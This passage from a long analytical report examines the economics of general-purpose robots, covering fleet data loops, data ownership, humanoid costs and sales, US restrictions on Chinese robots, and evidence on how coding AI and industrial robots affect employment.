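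Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. In four years its robots sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, which the company gives as more than 200,000 hours. That is roughly 500 parcels an hour. Goldberg says the robots drop a parcel a few times an hour. If "a few" means three, they drop about 0.6 per cent of parcels and have recorded some 600,000 failures, more than any laboratory could easily collect.

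Ambi later moved from sorting parcels to stacking them, which is a different skill, and Goldberg says the data helped. This is probably the best example of a loop in commercial robotics, though the account comes from people with a stake in the company. The loop is also limited to one industry, and data from 200,000 hours of handling parcels may teach a robot very little about cooking.

Amazon could run a larger learning loop. Press reports in December 2026 said that its robot model, FAR-1, was running on 500 robots. If each works 20 hours a day, they produce 10,000 hours of experience daily, as much as Physical Intelligence collected in a year for its first model. The number of hours doesn't measure their variety, and a fleet is a learning loop only if its failures go back into training and later versions fail less.

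Amazon has already reported a gain from another model, DeepFleet, which predicts the movements of the wheeled robots in its warehouses. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, the model helps assign jobs and avoid congestion, and makes the fleet 10 per cent more efficient. Robot traffic is unusually easy to learn from because the warehouse software already records where every robot is and when it arrives. A robot that handles objects needs a separate way to detect whether it has damaged them.

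### Who owns the data

Learning from paid work also requires the customer's permission. A robot's cameras may record unreleased products, the layout of a production line and the people who work there. Each customer also has a commercial reason to withhold its own data, even though it gains from the data others share. If a factory spends six months correcting a robot and the developer trains a shared model on those corrections, the factory's competitors get a better robot without doing that work.

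Language-model companies faced the same problem. Since March 2023, OpenAI has by default not trained on what businesses send through its interface, although such requests had helped it build earlier models. Amazon (2026) says that customers like downloadable models because they can keep control and customise the models with their own data. Robot developers may have to accept similar terms or offer lower prices in exchange for data. Either would weaken the loop, and this would hurt robotics more than it hurt language models, which could be trained on the web.

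The law settles only part of this. Under the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a firm that owns or rents a connected machine can obtain the data its use generates and share them with another company. The manufacturer needs a contract with that firm before it can use the non-personal data itself. A customer could therefore give its recordings to a rival developer, but would struggle to withdraw what a shared model had already learned from them. Recordings that identify workers also fall under privacy law, so a customer can't simply sign them away on its employees' behalf.

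## Building and paying for the machines

When a developer improves a coding model, every customer can use the new version within a day. An improved robot model can spread just as fast, but only to robots already built, shipped and installed. Each new customer needs another machine, which someone has to repair when it breaks.

Language models need expensive hardware too. Patel put the cost of the AI build-out at $2–4 trillion a year by 2030, counting chip factories and solar panels as well as data centres. But customers share this hardware. A programmer's request occupies a chip for a few seconds or minutes, and then the chip can serve someone in another country. A robot works at one site, so nobody elsewhere can use its spare hours. If it runs for 12,000 hours over five years, or about one shift a day, it is idle 73 per cent of the time.

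Installation also takes time. According to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AgiBot needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running, but only one to two weeks for each later copy. Even at one workstation a week, a team would need nearly two years to install a hundred.

### How far prices have fallen

In 2014 Levine worked with a PR2, a $400,000 research robot with two arms on a wheeled base. When he started his own laboratory at Berkeley, he bought arms for $30,000 each. By September 2025 his company was using arms that cost about $3,000 each, and he thought manufacturers could make them for a small fraction of that.

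The first of these prices is for a whole robot and the other two are for single arms, so it is fairer to say that arms became ten times cheaper, falling from $30,000 to $3,000, than that robots became 130 times cheaper. The cheaper arms are probably also less precise.

Engineers often describe falling costs with a learning curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published the idea in 1936, after noticing that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling. Solar panels have followed a similar curve for decades. If the first unit costs c₁ and each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction d, the nth unit costs

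c(n) = c₁ × (1 − d)^(log₂ n)

Suppose a humanoid costs $30,000 after manufacturers have built 50,000 of them, and the cost falls by 20 per cent each time the total number built doubles. At 100,000 robots the cost is $24,000, and at 1.6 million, after five doublings, it is a little under $10,000. The early doublings come quickly because the starting number is small, but later ones take far more robots for the same percentage saving.

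At that rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes more than ten doublings, or about 1,300 times as much production. Makers of research arms almost certainly did not increase production that much in the years Levine describes, so something else must explain most of the fall. Levine credited larger production runs and better motors and joints, but also software, because a robot that corrects itself with a camera can use a less precise arm. A company can save money by switching to a cheaper, less precise arm only once, so it would be rash to expect another tenfold fall based on the past trend.

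Average prices for humanoids are even harder to interpret. CGTN (2026) reports IDC's totals for 2025 as about 18,000 robots and $440 million, or roughly $24,000 each. The average for the first half of 2026 was about $29,600, lower than in the first half of 2025 but higher than in 2025 as a whole. The increase over the full-year average probably reflects a change in the mix of robots, since manufacturers are unlikely to have become worse at building them as output grew. Full-size humanoids cost much more than the small ones that schools buy.

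### The cost of an hour's work

A cheap robot can be an expensive worker if it is slow or needs a lot of help. A useful measure is the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (machine cost per hour + supervision cost per hour) / relative speed

Relative speed is the robot's output per hour divided by a person's. A $30,000 robot that works for 12,000 hours before it wears out, for example, costs $2.50 an hour. If it takes up a sixth of a supervisor's time, at $30 an hour, supervision adds $5 an hour, for a total of $7.50. If the robot works at half human speed, a human-equivalent hour costs $7.50 divided by 0.5, or $15.

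In this example, the robot's price matters less than its abilities. Halving the price saves $2.50 per human-equivalent hour, and even a free robot would still need $10 of supervision. Halving the supervision saves $5, and doubling the speed saves $7.50 if the faster robot needs no more help per hour.

Maintenance and installation raise the cost. Before listing on the stock market, Agility set out its prices for Digit in a filing with the American securities regulator. A customer buying the new model, Digit 5, pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). The total over five years is about $400,000, twice the price of the robot. At the same ratio, the $30,000 robot would cost $60,000 in all, and a human-equivalent hour would cost $20. The actual cost might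 be higher, because a technician's visit costs much the same whether the robot is cheap or expensive.

Agility mainly wants to rent Digit out through robots-as-a-service, an arrangement in which the customer pays for the robot's work over time and Agility keeps the machine. On a call with investors, Agility's managers used an illustrative figure of about $500,000 in revenue per robot over five years, which is about $42 an hour over 12,000 hours. With the same supervision and half speed as before, a human-equivalent hour costs about $93.

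The detailed terms are $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or $535,000 over five years. The monthly rent already covers maintenance. But 12,000 hours may be too few, since Agility designed Digit to work up to 20 hours a day, according to GeekWire. The cost per human-equivalent hour depends heavily on how many hours the customer can use, and on speed:

| Hours worked in five years | Rented, half human speed | Rented, full human speed | Bought, half human speed | Bought, full human speed |
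|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (one shift) | $99 | $50 | $77 | $38 |
| 24,000 (two shifts) | $55 | $27 | $43 | $22 |
| 30,000 (20 hours a day) | $46 | $23 | $37 | $18 |

All of these figures are based on 300 working days a year and $5 an hour for supervision, and they exclude interest. Compared with a warehouse worker who costs an employer $25 an hour, Digit saves money only if it works about as fast as a person and has at least two shifts of work to do. Agility has not published Digit's hourly output.

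Robots may be close to full human speed on some tasks. Apollo, a humanoid from the Texan company Apptronik, reached 96 per cent of the human baseline in warehouse tests such as gathering items into kits, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). But tests are short, and the denominator in the formula is the robot's average speed over five years, including the hours it spends stopped, waiting for someone.

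### What buyers have found

A programmer can try a coding tool for about $20 a month. A company that wants to test Digit in its own buildings pays about $500,000 to join Agility's trial programme, according to the filing cited in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). The same amount would rent nearly five robots for a year at the standard rate. A car maker can treat the fee as a research expense, but few small warehouse operators could.

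So far, few customers have paid Agility's prices. The company had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362. Four robots rented at the standard $8,500 a month would have brought in more than that over the six months, yet Agility had nine committed customer sites by October. Presumably some of those customers had not started paying, or were paying much less than the standard rate.

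The largest order is for 1,000 Digit 5 robots over three years, worth more than $300 million. That is about $100,000 per robot per year, close to the standard rent. However, the customer is a related party, meaning it has ties to Agility beyond buying robots. As it deploys the robots, it also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares at a set price. If the shares do well, the warrants could offset much of the rent. The order also depends on Agility reaching certain milestones with the Digit 5, and it has built only about ten of them. The order is some evidence that a large company wants humanoids, but weak evidence that an independent buyer would pay $100,000 a year for one.

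GXO is a better guide because it has run so many pilots of humanoid robots, more than 45 according to *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids With Plan For Up To 1,000 Apptronik* (Koetsier, 2026). Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the pilots have not yet produced a return, but he expects one in a couple of years.

In November 2026 GXO nevertheless signed a letter of intent with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollos over four years. The plan depends on the robots meeting agreed targets for productivity and safety in trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The first robots would arrive in late 2027. GXO is also taking Digit to two more warehouses in early 2027 and testing robots from a third company, Reflex Robotics.

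GXO's behaviour is consistent with Kelleher's forecast. The company must expect some return from humanoids to spend this much management time on them, but it has probably not found one yet, because it has not placed a firm order. Renting makes it easier for GXO to wait, because Apptronik carries most of the risk that Apollo will wear out early or become obsolete. Even if all 1,000 robots arrive, they will amount to less than 1 per cent of GXO's workforce of 150,000.

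Some narrower uses may pay back sooner. Sewing robots from the Chinese company Aitu are estimated to pay for themselves in 18 months. The $30,000 robot in the earlier example would take 20 months, not counting maintenance and installation. If it works 2,400 hours a year at half human speed, it replaces 1,200 hours of labour at $25 an hour, or $30,000 a year, and supervision costs $12,000 of that, leaving $18,000. A Digit bought outright and working two shifts a day at full human speed would replace $120,000 of labour a year. Subtracting $24,000 for supervision and $36,000 for maintenance leaves $60,000 a year, so it would take three years and eight months of an expected five-year life to recover the upfront cost of $220,000.

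### Factories and parts

Tesla has the most ambitious production plans. It closed its Model S and Model X car lines in Fremont, California, to make room for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Developments Today's *Tesla shifts factory planning toward humanoid robots* reports a capacity of one million robots a year for the first Optimus line and ten million for a later one in Texas.

Tesla began producing Optimus robots in Fremont in the last quarter of 2026. Elon Musk said on the company's 21 October earnings call that it would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That is 1.04 million a year, so he was describing the line at full capacity. He expected to start selling Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027.

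There is good reason to doubt that schedule. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and a year later he admitted none were doing useful work, according to Electrek. He has since become more cautious, warning on Tesla's previous earnings call that the start of production would be "quite flat and long" because so many of the parts are new. He said "there is no supply chain" for Optimus, whereas a car company can buy wheels and windscreens from existing suppliers.

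Many of those parts are actuators, the motor, gear and sensor units that move the joints. A typical industrial robot has four to six independent movements, while a humanoid can have more than 100 (Brady, 2026, *GXO CEO*). If a humanoid has 40 actuators, building a million robots a year takes 40 million actuators, or about 110,000 a day. If each actuator has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, about a third of the robots will need at least one repair that year (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33).

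Hands are especially hard to build because they need many small joints in a small space. Kelleher wants a robot that is strong enough to unload a lorry and dexterous enough to sort lipsticks, and he told Brady that spreading the fingers and closing them again would be "game-changing". Levine is less sure that robots need such hands. He told Patel that a robot with two fingers can do a lot, and that researchers should look for the least hardware that still works. If he is right, a useful robot could need far fewer actuators than Optimus and would be cheaper to build and repair.

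Other manufacturers already have more capacity than demand. Agility designed its factory in Salem, Oregon, to make up to 10,000 robots a year, but it plans to have only about 800 Digit 5s at work in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030. AgiBot took more than two years to make its first 5,000 robots and six months to make the next 10,000. Its head of supply chain, Zhan Kun, told China Daily that the main limit on commercial use was finding enough jobs that robots could do profitably, not manufacturing. He also said chip supply was a problem.

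Zhan has an interest in reassuring customers that AgiBot can deliver. But his account fits Agility's sales and the shipment figures, which show most humanoids going to laboratories, schools and exhibitions. Tesla's difficulties come partly from its choice to make an unusual design mostly by itself.

### China's share and American restrictions

AP's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) puts China's share of the humanoid market at roughly 85 per cent, and American companies depend on Chinese suppliers too. Figure, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics still rely on China for motors, actuators, batteries and rare-earth materials, according to IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026). (The strongest small magnets, which compact motors need, contain rare earths.)

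On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States, stopped approving new foreign-made mobile robots, citing national security. The rule covers robots heavier than about two kilograms that sense their surroundings, move along the ground and connect wirelessly, including robot vacuum cleaners as well as humanoids.

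The FCC's rule is narrower than the ban newspapers described. Foreign companies can keep selling models that the FCC has already approved, and can get conditional approval for new ones if they move production to the United States. The rule also exempts industrial arms that stay in one place. Chinese companies can therefore still sell a pair of arms bolted to a table, but not a new model with the same arms on a wheeled base, even if both run the same software.

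IDC estimates that if the rule lasted until 2030, American shipments of humanoids would be 41 per cent below its main forecast in 2027 and 58 per cent below in 2030. The shortfall for robot vacuum cleaners would be much smaller, because their makers can keep selling older models for longer. IDC does not expect American humanoid makers to reach mass production until the end of 2028, so they could not quickly fill the gap. The percentages depend on IDC's assumptions about a very young market, but a shortfall is plausible because keeping out foreign robots does not increase the supply of American actuators.

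Congress may go further. The annual defence bill, which the House of Representatives passed in July, would restrict the Defense Department's purchases of humanoid robots from countries it regards as adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

Restrictions like these can slow learning as well as sales. Levine told Patel that he cares about the cost of robots mainly because cheaper robots can be deployed in larger numbers and collect more data. An American developer that pays twice as much for each robot can record half as much experience on the same budget. Borders have been less of an obstacle for software developers, because an American company can download a Chinese language model in an afternoon without anyone having to manufacture another copy.

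### Industrial robots since 1961

The history of factory robots gives some idea of how fast such machines spread. In 1961, General Motors installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal parts out of a casting machine. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted about 542,000 robots installed worldwide in 2024 and about 4.66 million in operation.

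Annual installations of industrial robots more than doubled in the ten years to 2024, but nearly all of that growth came before 2022, and the number has barely changed since. China accounted for 54 per cent of installations in 2024, and China, Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany together accounted for about 80 per cent. Car and electronics makers bought nearly half of the robots. After six decades, industrial robots remain concentrated in a few countries and in industries that make large numbers of identical things.

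Robot arms are expensive, and by a common rule of thumb a working installation costs two to three times as much as the robot itself, once fixtures, programming and safety fences are included. A workshop that makes forty of a part has far fewer units to spread that cost over than a factory that makes a million identical car doors.

If general-purpose robots need much less engineering, they could spread to places that industrial robots never reached. Agility's deployment fee is only 10 per cent of Digit's purchase price, a hopeful sign that they might. But the fee may leave out much of what the customer spends, such as staff time and changes to its own software. Digit's first jobs have also been in large warehouses and car-parts plants, the kind of site where conventional automation already works well.

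The flat figures since 2021 are another reason for caution. Manufacturers of industrial robots have decades of experience and a mature supply chain, and they could have made more robots if customers had wanted them. Demand for a machine that works can still stop growing for years if the industries that use it aren't building new factories.

### What yearly doubling would produce

Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 by IDC's count, so 50,000 is a reasonable round number for the year. It may prove low, since AgiBot alone expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000. To do so, AgiBot would have to ship nearly four times as many in the second half of the year as IDC counted for it in the first. If world output starts at 50,000 and doubles every year, it grows as follows:

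| Year | Humanoids made that year | Total since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 2028 | 200,000 | 350,000 |
| 2029 | 400,000 | 750,000 |
| 2030 | 800,000 | 1,550,000 |

If each robot works at half human speed for two shifts a day, it does as much as one full-time worker, and all 1.55 million robots would do the work of 1.55 million people. The International Labour Organization estimates the world's workforce at roughly 3.5 billion, about a quarter of them in farming alone, so there are probably more than a billion manual workers. If so, the robots would do less than 0.16 per cent of the world's manual work.

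That would slightly exceed the thousandth of physical work that Patel asked Levine about, but only if every robot were put to work. If only 31 per cent went to workplaces and homes, as in the first half of 2026, the robots would replace the work of about 480,000 people, half of that thousandth. Faster robots working 20 hours a day would do more, and so would general-purpose robots that are not humanoids, which the table leaves out.

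Money would not be the main obstacle at this scale. At $30,000 each, the 800,000 robots made in 2030 would cost $24 billion, about 1 per cent of the yearly spending on AI infrastructure that Patel described. At Digit's purchase price they would cost $160 billion, still well within what large companies spend on equipment.

Six more years of doubling would bring output to about 51 million robots in 2036, with roughly 100 million in use, a tenth of the billion. The world's car makers produce about 90 million vehicles a year, after more than a century of building factories and suppliers. Levine answered Patel's worry about numbers by asking how many iPhones existed in 2001. Apple sold 1.4 million in 2007 and 231 million in 2015, nearly doubling sales every year for eight years. Growth on this scale has therefore happened before, but an iPhone weighs less than 200 grams, needs no installation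 and was useful to almost anyone on the day they bought it.

Unlike phones, capable robots could help build more of their own kind, as Levine also pointed out. They could assemble actuators or load the machines that cut gears. This could speed up production considerably once robots are good at factory work, but it can't help much before then. Manufacturers would also have to replace robots as they wore out. If each lasts five years, keeping 100 million at work takes 20 million new ones every year.

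## Effects on jobs and skills

A robot can do as much work as one person without eliminating a job, because the employer may have had nobody to do that work, or may sell more once the work becomes cheaper. The same applies to coding tools, which have had longer to affect employment.

### Augmentation and substitution

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A tool substitutes for a worker when it does a task in the worker's place. It augments the worker when it helps the worker do the task faster or better. One tool can do both in the same job. A coding agent that writes all of a programmer's tests substitutes for her in testing, but she may get more done overall if she spends the time saved on design.

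Augmentation can still reduce employment. Suppose an assistant makes each of ten programmers 25 per cent more productive without finishing any task by itself. Eight of them can then do the work of ten. Their employer could dismiss two, or keep all ten and sell 25 per cent more software, if customers want it.

How much more customers buy when the price falls by 1 per cent is called the elasticity of demand, ε. If productivity rises by a fraction g and employers pass the whole saving on, the price falls by about g and sales rise by about εg. But each unit sold needs about g less labour, so

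change in employment ≈ (ε − 1) × g

If productivity rises by 25 per cent, employment falls by about 12.5 per cent when the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and rises by about 12.5 per cent when it is 1.5. These figures come from an approximation that works best for small gains. With a constant elasticity, the exact figures are a fall of 10.6 per cent and a rise of 11.8 per cent.

Prices usually fall by less than the productivity gain g, because employers keep some of the saving and wages are only part of the price. If the price falls by a fraction s of g, employment changes by about (sε − 1) × g. With an elasticity ε of 1.5 and s of one half, a 25 per cent productivity gain cuts employment by about 6 per cent.

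The elasticity of demand can also change. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) gives cloth as an example. Machines removed most of the labour from weaving in the nineteenth century, yet textile employment grew for decades because cheaper cloth attracted so many new buyers. By the middle of the twentieth century people already had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer raised sales enough to protect jobs.

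### How many developers there are

Bessen counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, a record, and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Output per developer grew by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9 per cent a year before that. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year, so firms needed more developers even though each produced more.

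Bessen concludes that demand for software is elastic enough for AI to keep adding jobs. That may be right, but the figures don't establish it, because people also bought more software for reasons other than price, such as owning smartphones. The effect on jobs also depends on how fast output per developer rises. It rose by 150 per cent over 22 years, which gave firms time to think of new things to build. The same rise in five years might be too fast for demand to keep up.

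In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) studied a broader group of occupations that involve a lot of programming. Employment in this group grew by nearly 5 per cent a year before ChatGPT. To allow for slumps in particular industries, they calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same share of coders in its workforce. Measured against that, growth has been about 3 percentage points a year slower since ChatGPT. Over a little more than three years, this adds up to roughly 10 per cent fewer coders than the old trend would have produced. The number of developers can therefore be at a record high even though growth has slowed markedly.

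### Young workers in American payrolls

Total employment can stay stable while who gets hired changes. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could do or speed up the occupation's tasks. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed.

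Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is now 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. The first version of the study gave 13 per cent, using a calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Older workers show no comparable gap.

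The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on Anthropic's Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Young people's employment showed a clear fall only with the handing over of tasks, by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in such use. We would expect this pattern if substitution were driving the decline.

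The shortfall may not be as large across the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. For professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points, so the result looks more reliable for industries like software than for the economy as a whole.

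The ADP sample also contains few very small firms. *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders as smaller businesses pick up the hiring slack* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) describes smaller employers taking on some of the graduates that larger ones no longer hire. If this is common, some of the missing jobs have moved to firms outside the sample.

### Danish workplaces that did and didn't adopt

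Unlike the payroll study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) could identify which firms used AI. In late 2024, the study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The results rule out average effects of more than 2 per cent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The study found no effect even among workers who reported saving over an hour a day. Most users (85 per cent) said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

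Employment of young people also fell in several of these occupations in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut their share of young workers more than others did. Humlum and Vestergaard's data rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point at those workplaces, which made up 43 per cent of the total. Chatbot adoption could therefore account for less than a quarter of the overall fall, or at most about 0.14 of about 0.6 percentage points.

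The Danish results are the best evidence that something other than AI caused much of the early decline, but they have limits. A firm that had not yet adopted AI would count as a non-adopter even if it had stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to replace them. The records also end in December 2024, before coding agents became common, so they provide strong evidence about chat assistants but only weak evidence about agents. The American shortfall has kept widening since then.

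### Hiring in 2026

Demand for developers has partly recovered since agents arrived. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, reports that American software postings rose by almost 15 per cent between February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, and mid-2026, while postings overall fell by 7 per cent. Software postings were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, which implies that they were about 37 per cent below it in February 2025.

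Senior roles made up 71 per cent of the increase in job postings in the year to May 2026. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) compares this increase with a 20 per cent fall in young developers' employment, although published accounts disagree about when to start measuring the fall. Researchers at Harvard and INSEAD found that start-ups built around AI do 15 per cent less entry-level hiring than their peers, according to Stan's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (2026). Founders of such companies may have wanted small, senior teams anyway.

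### Other explanations for the decline

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI falling after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT, when AI models could do very little. Higher rates make investors less willing to fund growth, and a firm that isn't growing can easily stop hiring junior staff.

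Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the fall in employment by adjusting for how strongly each occupation had responded to rates in the past. The adjustment changed the estimated relative fall for young workers in the most exposed group from 17.9 points to 17.8. The test is imperfect because the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. But the gap also kept widening after rates fell, which is hard to explain by rates alone.

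Earlier over-hiring explains part of the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations. Their employment rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations in the first months of the pandemic, and has since dropped by about 30. Over-hiring can explain the first 13 points of that drop, but not the other 17, which took employment below its earlier relative level.

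Tax rules gave American firms another reason to cut back on developers. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction for domestic software development over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed $189,000 in tax (21 per cent of the remaining $900,000) despite having made no profit. The tax rules can't explain the decline, which looks much the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But they may have contributed to the recovery, because Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025, a few months after Claude Code appeared.

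Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated fall halves, to about 9 points. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, this adjustment is right and AI's effect is smaller than the unadjusted estimate suggests. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. AI is probably one cause of the fall in junior hiring, and its share of the fall may well have grown since 2024, but nobody can yet say how large that share is.

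### Do experts gain most?

Levine told Patel that coding assistants raise productivity most for experts, by which he meant software engineers in general rather than people who can't program. The growth in job postings for developers is consistent with this claim.

The evidence is mixed on which programmers benefit most. Only experienced programmers gained in Daniotti and colleagues' data, but less experienced ones gained more in Cui and colleagues' trial at Microsoft. In a study of customer-service staff, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond also found that an AI assistant helped novices most and the best workers very little.

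The type of tool may explain some of this. An assistant that suggests the next line of code, or the next reply to a customer, gives a novice something an expert would have thought of without help. An agent that does the whole task leaves the person to specify the work and judge the result, and both take experience. If so, experts should gain relatively more as agents replace assistants. But even an expert gains little on a job that takes longer to explain than to do, as the developers in METR's study found in early 2025.

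Firms that want more senior engineers and fewer juniors may eventually run short of both. Suppose a company has 100 senior engineers and loses five a year. Training a junior takes five years, and half leave before they finish, so the company hires ten juniors a year to replace the seniors it loses. If it hires only eight, it will still have 100 senior engineers for the next five years. After that, the number will fall by one a year, because only four juniors will qualify each year to replace the five seniors who leave.

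A company that doesn't train juniors can hire senior engineers that its competitors trained, but this doesn't work if every company tries it. Juniors used to offset part of the cost of their training by doing simple, necessary work, which is the work agents now do most cheaply. But AI may also help people learn a trade faster. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. If agents keep improving, companies may also need fewer senior engineers in ten years than they do now.

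### What industrial robots did to employment

Industrial robots have a longer record than language models. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published the best-known American study in 2020. For the period between 1990 and 2007, they compared local areas that had more jobs in the industries where robots were spreading with areas that had fewer. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three jobs per robot, and reduced wages by 0.42 per cent.

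Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues studied the same question in Germany and found a different result. Areas with more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained as many in services. Most existing factory workers kept their jobs and took on new tasks. The losses fell mainly on young people entering the labour market, because factories hired fewer of them. American payroll data show the same pattern for AI.

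Studies of individual firms find more favourable effects for those that adopt robots. Michael Koch and colleagues followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that those that adopted robots increased output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and employment by about 10 per cent, while firms without robots lost jobs. In France, Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge also found that adopters grew at the expense of competitors, and that adoption reduced employment across the industry.

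These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a firm with 100 workers adopts robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110, while its rivals shrink from 300 workers to 280. A study of firms would find that robots raised the adopter's employment by 10 per cent, while a study of the industry would find a fall of 2.5 per cent. A study of the whole area might find no change if the 10 people left without work found jobs in services. Firm studies are therefore a poor guide to total employment. For the same reason, finding no effect at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots doesn't rule out effects on their competitors, though Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such effects and found little sign of them.

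The difference between the United States and Germany is more puzzling, because both studies compared local areas. German manufacturers export heavily, so lower costs could win them customers abroad and protect some jobs. Most large German plants also have elected worker representatives, who often accept slower wage growth or retraining in return for job security. Neither explanation fully accounts for the new jobs in services.

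### Who would direct the robots

Levine expects a person and a robot to do better together than either would alone, and in some trades this is easy to imagine. An electrician could decide where the cables go, have a robot pull them through the walls, and then test the result. Like a senior engineer using an AI agent, she would spend her time on the parts that need judgement, and she could wire more houses.

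Many manual jobs have no part left for the worker once robots do the physical work. Someone who carries containers from a shelf to a conveyor, for example, makes few decisions that a supervisor would still have to make. If one person can supervise six robots that each work at half human speed, the robots do the work of three people, and at best one of those three becomes the supervisor. With more reliable robots, that might fall to one in fifty.

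Growth in demand is also less likely to save these jobs. Suppose moving goods around a warehouse accounts for 5 per cent of the price shoppers pay. Even if the elasticity of demand is 2, a 25 per cent gain in productivity lowers prices so little that warehouse employment falls by about 22 per cent. For home repairs, where labour might be 80 per cent of the price, the same gain and elasticity would raise employment by about 15 per cent. An elasticity that high is possible because many people put off repairs, cleaning or care they can't afford. The cost of the robots would reduce both the fall in prices and any new jobs.

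No study has yet examined how humanoids affect employment, and the sites that Sellers describes are too small to support one. At each site, robots do one task in one controlled area. BMW, which has moved from Figure's robots to testing another company's humanoid in Leipzig, describes humanoids as an addition to its existing automation.

### Labour shortages and unions

Nobody loses a job when a robot fills a vacancy that would have stayed open. Musk says Tesla will first offer Optimus for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work, which employers often struggle to staff. Labour shortages seem to speed up adoption. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing workforces installed more industrial robots, and that ageing accounted for about a third of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

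Karen Eggleston and colleagues studied Japanese nursing homes, which have trouble finding staff, and used differences in local subsidies to isolate the effect of robots. Homes that adopted robots found it easier to keep their staff and employed more carers and nurses, though the extra jobs were on flexible contracts. Most of these robots helped carers with part of the job by lifting or monitoring residents. A robot that could do the whole job might have the opposite effect. Even if it only filled vacancies, it might hold down wages, because a shortage of workers normally pushes them up.

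Unions can slow the adoption of robots. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck in October 2024 and won a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports until 2030. In January 2026, the union at Hyundai in South Korea said no humanoid robot would enter the company's plants without an agreement. Hyundai plans to introduce them first at a factory in Georgia, where that union has no members.

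Unions also make robots more attractive to employers by raising wages. For example, a Digit robot that costs $22 to do an hour's worth of human work is too expensive to replace someone who costs $20 an hour, but it would save money if a union had raised that worker's cost to $30. An employer might therefore automate sooner at sites where the union can raise pay but has no say over equipment.

### Supervising from another country

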